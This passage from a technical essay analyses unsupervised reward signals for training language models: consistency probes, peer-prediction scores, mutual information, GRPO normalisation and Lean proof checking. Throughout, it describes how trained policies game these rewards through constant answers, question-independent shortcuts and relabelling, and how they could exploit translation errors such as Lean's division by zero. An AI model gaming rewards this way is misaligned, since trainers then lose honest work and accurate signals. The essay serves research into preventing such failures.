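where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" texts. The squared difference is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the minimum discourages the probe from settling on 0.5 for both. The method's premise was that truth satisfies these requirements and few other features of a language model do.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes/no property of the questions satisfies both terms equally well. Let $h$ be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest. Setting $p^+=h$ and $p^-=1-h$ makes both terms zero. With 100 questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ such properties, and only one gives every correct answer.

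Some probes with zero loss use familiar degenerate strategies. A probe that detects only whether the text ends in "Yes" answers yes to every question, so it gives a constant answer. The method removes much of that signal by normalising the "Yes" and "No" activations separately. A probe that reverses every correct answer also has zero loss, just as a policy that adds one to every answer earns full reward. The original researchers used labels to decide which direction meant "true".

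The proof by Farquhar and colleagues shows only that such probes exist, so they ran experiments to test whether training finds them. In one, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film-review prompt. They then applied contrast-consistent search and two simpler unsupervised methods to the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance (50%). The two simpler methods mostly sorted the prompts by the added word. Contrast-consistent search identified the word perfectly in many runs but not in others, although the runs differed only in the probe's random starting values.

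A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may only have detected whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice. Another experiment avoids that problem by having the probes classify a new text on which Alice had given no opinion. The prompt first showed her classifying other short texts by topic, always wrongly when the topic was a company. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but were accurate on other topics. The simpler methods mostly gave the correct answer.

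The comparison with agreement rewards is limited because the probes read a model that did not change, and the researchers planted the distractions themselves. An agreement reward changes the policy, so it can strengthen a habit that was weak at the start. The variation between runs is still relevant, since some found the truth and others found something else despite having identical objectives.

Farquhar and colleagues expect that methods with more consistency requirements would avoid distractions as crude as "Banana" and "Shed". But they doubt these methods would isolate the model's knowledge, because a language model can also represent what other people believe, and a coherent set of false beliefs passes the same consistency tests as a true one.

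## What must be added so that constant answers stop paying?

A policy that always answers 0 gives matching answers to two wordings of one question, but also to unrelated questions. None of the agreement rewards described so far accounts for matches between unrelated questions. Subtracting a penalty for agreement between different questions would stop a constant answer from earning reward.

Zhang and colleagues come close to this idea. They call the signal in their paraphrase check "contrastive agreement" and cite as an inspiration SimCLR, a 2020 method for training image-recognition networks without labels. SimCLR trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered versions of one image and different outputs for different images. The pairs of different images, called negative pairs, keep the network from giving every image the same output. The paraphrase check has no negative pairs,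 so a rollout's reward doesn't depend on the policy's answers to other questions.

### Paying for reports that nobody can check

Peer prediction is the study of how to pay people for honest reports when nobody knows the truth. Its simplest rule, which *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) calls output agreement, scores people by how often their answers match someone else's. This is an agreement reward, so people can score highly by all giving the same answer to every question.

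Scoring one question at a time can't remove that weakness, at least in the simplest case, where two people answer one question with two possible answers. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2005 proof about this case. If a payment rule uses only the two people's answers, and neither person can gain by being dishonest while the other is honest, then they can always earn more by coordinating on answers that ignore the question than by both being honest.

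*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) solved the two-answer case by using several questions. It considers workers who rate items as high or low quality, such as students who grade each other's assignments. A worker who rates everything "high" saves effort and agrees with everyone who does the same. The paper's rule rewards two workers for agreeing on a shared item, then subtracts the agreement expected by chance, estimated from their ratings of other items. If both always report "high", each earns 1 − 1 = 0. Tossing a coin also earns 0 on average, whatever the coin's bias.

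Shnayder and colleagues extended the rule to any number of answers. For two sources $A$ and $B$, the expected score is

$$S = P(A_i=B_i)-P(A_i=B_j),\qquad i\neq j$$

where $A_i$ is the answer of source $A$ to question $i$. If $A$ always answers 0, both terms equal the share of questions on which $B$ answers 0, so the score is zero even if only one source is constant.

The table applies the formula to several strategies. It assumes that two sources that work through the problems agree on 65% of questions, and that their answers to two different questions match by chance 10% of the time. It also assumes equal numbers of numerical and multiple-choice questions for the format rule, and the 5% in the last row.

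| What both sources do | Agreement on the same question | Agreement on different questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Work through the problem | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Work through the problem, then add one | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Answer 0 or A, depending on the format | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Return the largest number in the question | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

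Adding one leaves every match in place, so the score can't distinguish the truth from a shared relabelling of it.

The format rule scores almost as well as honestly working out the answers because a training set with mixed formats violates the theory's assumption that nothing distinguishes the questions in advance. Comparing each question only with others of the same format would reduce the rule's score to 0.

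The last row is more worrying because a shortcut beats honest work by a wide margin. Shnayder and colleagues call this the problem of unintended signals. For example, students might grade essays by length, or workers might label images by the colour of the top-left pixel. Honest work is safe only if it scores higher than any strategy based on such features. In the earlier example with two questions and ten answers, 100 rules passed the paraphrase check. The penalty removes the ten constant rules, but the other 90 still get full reward.

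The extended rule can also reward people for merging similar answers. Suppose two people label pictures as ape, monkey or leopard, and each uses the three labels 35%, 35% and 30% of the time. They disagree on 30% of pictures, always because one says ape and the other says monkey. Honest labels score 0.70 − 0.335 = 0.365. If both write "ape" for either animal, they score 1.00 − 0.58 = 0.42. Honesty is the best strategy under the rule when one person's honest answer makes every different answer less likely from the other person. In peer grades from 17 online courses, this condition held for about a third of the grading questions with three options and for none with more.

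Shnayder and colleagues' remedy counts any positively correlated pair of answers as a match, so confusing ape with monkey is not penalized. Answering honestly and blurring the two then earn the same reward. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) guarantees a strict advantage for honesty only when no two answers have the same pattern of correlations. The remedy also requires knowing which pairs are correlated. In Shnayder and colleagues' proof, the number of questions needed to estimate this grows with the cube of the number of possible answers, which is manageable for four options but infeasible for open-ended mathematics.

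### From agreement to information

Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Water from Two Rocks*, connect this score to co-training. They use the term "naive agreement" for the case in which two predictors agree perfectly because both are constant, and propose rewarding mutual information instead. Mutual information measures how much one source's answer reveals about the other's. One version of it starts from the difference

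$$\Delta(x,y)=P(A=x,B=y)-P(A=x)\,P(B=y)$$

which is positive when answers $x$ and $y$ occur together more often than chance would produce. Adding up the absolute values of $\Delta$ over all pairs gives the mutual information.

The peer-prediction score sums only the entries for matching answers, $\Delta(x,x)$. All entries sum to zero, so the positive ones sum to half the total of the absolute values. If matching answers are the only positively correlated pairs, the score is therefore half the mutual information. If a source always gives the same answer, every entry is zero, and so is the score.

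Kong and Schoenebeck prove that the best possible forecasts from each view maximise their version of this reward if the two views are independent given the true answer. Under some further conditions, only those forecasts and their relabellings maximise it. Their objective therefore rules out constant answers without Blum and Mitchell's separate requirement of a weakly useful predictor.

The independence assumption remains the weak point. Kong and Schoenebeck's running example is forecasting whether a startup will succeed. If both sources reveal the sex of its chief executive and both forecasters use it, they earn reward for doing so even if the executive's sex has no bearing on success. Two wordings of a mathematics question share far more information than that, including all their numbers.

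### How GRPO can undo the penalty

The obvious way to use the score in training is to give each rollout 1 for matching its label, minus the share of other questions that have the rollout's answer as their label. Suppose 0 is the label on 20% of questions. A rollout that ends in 0 then earns 0.8 on those questions and −0.2 on the rest. If the model becomes slightly more likely to answer 0 on every question, and less likely to give answers that are never labels, each extra 0 gains 0.8 on a fifth of the questions and loses 0.2 on the other four fifths. These cancel on average, so the reward no longer encourages the kind of general shift towards one answer that produced collapse in Ding's model.

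Standard GRPO disrupts this balance because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. In the earlier hard question, two answers were zero and the other six were all different, which gave each zero an advantage of +1.73. With the penalty, the zeros receive 0.8 instead of 1 and the others still receive about 0, but dividing by the smaller standard deviation produces the same advantages as before. The penalty would therefore have almost no effect on the questions where a constant answer becomes more common.

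Leaving out the division, as some variants of GRPO do, would avoid this. So would comparing each group with one randomly chosen question, as Shnayder and colleagues' rule does. If that question's label is also 0, the zeros earn 1 − 1 = 0, the same as the other rollouts, and the group produces no update. This removes 20% of the push towards 0 on questions labelled 0 when 0 is the label on 20% of all questions, and 90% of it when 0 is the label on 90%. The protection therefore gets stronger as the constant answer spreads, while the paraphrase check's protection gets weaker.

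These results follow from the formulas, and none of the agreement-reward experiments described earlier tested them. Like an outside label, the penalty can't fix a policy that already answers 0 everywhere.

### Common answers can be correct

Penalizing common answers also penalizes some correct ones, because many mathematics problems have small whole numbers as their answers.

When the label is right, this does little harm, because the correct answer still earns the highest reward. If 2 is the label on 20% of questions, a correct 2 earns 0.8, and every other answer to that question earns 0 or less.

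The penalty does harm on hard questions with unreliable labels. Suppose the true answer is 2, but the vote produces 2 only 15% of the time and otherwise picks one of many scattered wrong answers. Rewarding agreement alone would still favour 2. With the penalty, a rollout that ends in 2 earns 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05 on average, while a rare wrong answer that wins 2% of the votes earns about +0.02. The penalty has some logic here, since a vote that picks 2 less often on this question than on others is no evidence for 2, but training would still push the policy away from the correct answer.

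The problem is worst when one answer dominates. In Dasgupta and Ghosh's setting, two workers who are each right with probability $p$ have an expected score of

$$2(2p-1)^2\,P(H)\,P(L)$$

where $P(H)$ and $P(L)$ are the true shares of high- and low-quality items. (The paper's printed formula omits the factor of 2.) With $p=0.9$, honest work scores 0.32 when the shares are equal and only 0.06 when 95% of the items are high-quality. Dasgupta and Ghosh scale up the payments to compensate, but scaling also magnifies the noise.

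Rewarding a policy for giving each answer about as often as it should occur can't replace the penalty, because a policy that drew answers at random with the right frequencies would also earn the reward. Like the penalty, DINO's centring, which subtracts the average output, is biased against common outputs. I think this bias is a reason to choose the comparison question carefully rather than to drop the penalty.

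### Questions altered to change the answer

A carefully chosen comparison would be an altered copy of the question with a different answer. For example, changing 17 × 6 to 17 × 7 changes the answer from 102 to 119. A rollout on the original earns 1 if it matches the label of a faithful rewording and loses 1 if it matches the label of the altered copy. A correct answer of 102 then earns 1, however common 102 is in the rest of the training set.

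Always answering 0 earns 1 − 1 = 0. The format rule also earns 0 because the copy keeps the format, and so does the largest-number shortcut because it returns 17 both times. But if the alteration had changed the 17 to 19, the shortcut would have returned two different numbers and passed. So which shortcuts this method catches depends on what the alteration leaves unchanged. It doesn't catch most misconceptions. If the car in the earlier example returns at 80 km/h instead of 60, the tempting wrong answer changes from 50 to 60, and the correct one changes from 48 to 53⅓.

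The subtraction also fixes a flaw in the paraphrase check, which rewarded a constant answer more than a perfect solver when some rewordings accidentally changed the correct answer. If 11% of rewordings change the correct answer and 10% of alterations leave it unchanged, the solver now gets a reward of 0.79 and the constant answer gets 0.

The method's weakness is that some alterations don't change the answer. For example, if y = 2/(x² + x − 6) is changed to y = 5/(x² + x − 6), the graph still has two vertical asymptotes. A policy that solves both versions then earns 0, while one that solves the first and gets the second wrong earns 1. Checking that the answer has changed generally requires solving both versions, and a program that could do that could supply the labels itself.

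Using altered questions requires rewriting each question and generating a third group of rollouts for it. The paraphrase experiments described earlier used only rewrites meant to preserve the answer, so they don't show whether altered questions would prevent collapse.

### Does the answer say anything about the question?

Another approach measures information directly, with a separate model as the instrument. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) adapts peer prediction to both the evaluation and the training of language models. A third model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer $A_t$ is, before and after reading another participant's answer $A_s$. The participant who wrote $A_s$ earns

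$$\log P(A_t\mid A_s)-\log P(A_t)$$

An answer earns a positive score if it helps the expert predict other answers. If everyone always answers 0 and the expert has learned to expect this, it assigns the other answers probability 1 whether or not it sees the answer being scored, so the score is 0.

This protection depends on the expert having learned the policy's habit of answering 0. Suppose an expert that hasn't learned the habit gives 0 a probability of 5% at first, then 60% after reading one answer of 0. The constant answer then earns a reward of log 12, or about 2.5. The method also rewards the expert for accurate probabilities, so the expert should eventually learn the habit, but the policy can gain reward from it until then. According to the paper, honest policies are locally optimal, meaning that small departures from honesty don't increase the reward. A very different strategy could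 still earn as much or more.

Any rule that both participants follow and the expert can decode also gets a high score, so question-dependent shortcuts are rewarded here too. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers.

*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) uses negatives in a related way, scoring a reasoning step by how much it raises the information shared with the correct answer, relative to plausible wrong answers. This took 84% less time than estimating each step's value from repeated rollouts. But the method needs the correct answer, so the work doesn't show whether information rewards prevent collapse without an answer key.

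### How much truth is enough?

Dasgupta and Ghosh show that a little outside truth can make honest effort essentially the only stable outcome. It is enough that each item has some chance, however small, of going to a trusted worker who reports honestly and is right more than half the time, even if nobody knows which workers are trusted.

That result depends on their subtraction. With a plain agreement reward, constant answers still get the highest reward when only a few questions have true labels. Suppose a policy matches its own vote in 65% of rollouts and is right in 50%, and 5% of true answers are 0. If a share $\lambda$ of the questions have true labels, the policy's average reward is $0.65-0.15\lambda$, while always answering 0 gets $1-0.95\lambda$. Always answering 0 gets more until about 44% of the questions have true labels. With labels on only 1%, each labelled question would need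 about 77 times the normal weight to close the gap, and the policy might memorise those answers, as Rahman and colleagues' Llama model apparently did with eight problems.

A proof checker can supply truth on many more questions. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, let the policy's majority vote propose an answer and then try to prove it in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked mathematics:

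1. One model translates the question and the proposed answer into a formal statement.
2. A second model checks that the translation is faithful.
3. A third model makes up to 16 attempts at a proof, which Lean checks.

If a proof of an answer succeeds, rollouts with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. A model that always answers 0 is therefore rewarded only on problems where the system accepts 0 as the answer. Answers that come from shortcuts, misconceptions or relabellings are likewise rewarded only where the system accepts them.

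When no proof succeeds, a fallback reward turns against the majority. Let $\alpha$ be the majority's share of the rollouts. For a minority rollout, let $z_i$ be the share of the other minority rollouts that agree with it, and let $\bar z$ be the average of these shares. The rewards are

$$r_i=\begin{cases}-c\alpha+c\alpha^2 & \text{majority}\\ \alpha(z_i-\bar z)+c\alpha^2 & \text{minority}\end{cases}$$

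with $c=0.01$. In the earlier group with five zeros and three correct answers of 142, the zeros earn −0.0023 and the others +0.0039. GRPO's division, which undermined the cross-question penalty, helps here. It turns these tiny rewards into advantages of −0.77 and +1.29, exactly what an answer key would have given. On the hard question with two zeros and six scattered answers, each zero gets −1.73 instead of +1.73.

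### What the proof checker achieved

Chen and colleagues trained three models for six passes through the 7,500 MATH problems, or about 350 updates. Validation accuracy rose steadily with the proof checker. With majority voting, Qwen3-1.7B-Base's answers to each question quickly collapsed to a single dominant one, while the proof checker kept them varied. But they describe the majority-vote accuracy curves as noisy and suboptimal, not as collapsing, so the curves are a weak test of whether the proof checker prevents a collapse in accuracy.

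A better test comes from training Qwen2.5-7B directly on benchmark questions without their answers. On AIME 2024 and AMC, the majority-vote run improved slightly and then fell below its starting point, while the run with the proof checker kept improving.

The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks after training on MATH.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base (%) | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
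|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Proof check; no reward without a proof | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Proof check; majority rewarded without a proof | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |
| Proof check with the fallback above | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| True answers | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

The full method matches training on true answers, but the third row is a reason to doubt the precision of these comparisons. It rewards the majority answer with or without a proof, which is the same as majority voting, so its scores should match those in the first row. They differ by 4.4 points for one Qwen model and 7.3 for the other, more than the full method's lead over majority voting. In the third row, both Qwen models scored 0 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 but kept their scores on the easier GSM8K, which looks like a collapse confined to hard questions. The first row's scores may come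 from before a similar collapse, but Chen and colleagues instead treat the two rewards as different.

### Where proof checking fails

Lean doesn't accept invalid proofs, but the system can still accept a wrong answer if the proof is of a mistranslated question. On the training set, 84.5% of the answers the system accepted were correct, compared with 75.9% for a 72-billion-parameter language-model judge. A policy could learn to exploit a systematic translation error. For instance, Lean's standard library defines division by zero as 0, so a careless translation could make 0 provable where the true answer is "undefined". Chen and colleagues do not report a policy that learned to exploit such errors.

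The system also failed to certify 12% of correct answers, and the fallback then favors a wrong answer over the correct one. Suppose that, of eight rollouts for 17 × 6, four correctly answer 102, three answer 112 and one answers 96. If the proof attempt fails, 112 gets an advantage of +0.84, while 102 gets −0.02. Giving no reward without a proof would avoid this, but the model would learn nothing from those questions.

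Proof checking at first tripled the time per update, from about 100 seconds to 300 for Qwen2.5-7B, although reusing stored results reduces this time as answers repeat. The three helper models have 32 billion parameters each, far more than the policies they train. The translator produced a valid formal statement for 95% of MATH-500 problems but only 67% of AIME 2025 problems, so proofs are least available for hard questions, where a constant answer most easily wins the vote. Many questions outside mathematics have no formal statement to prove.
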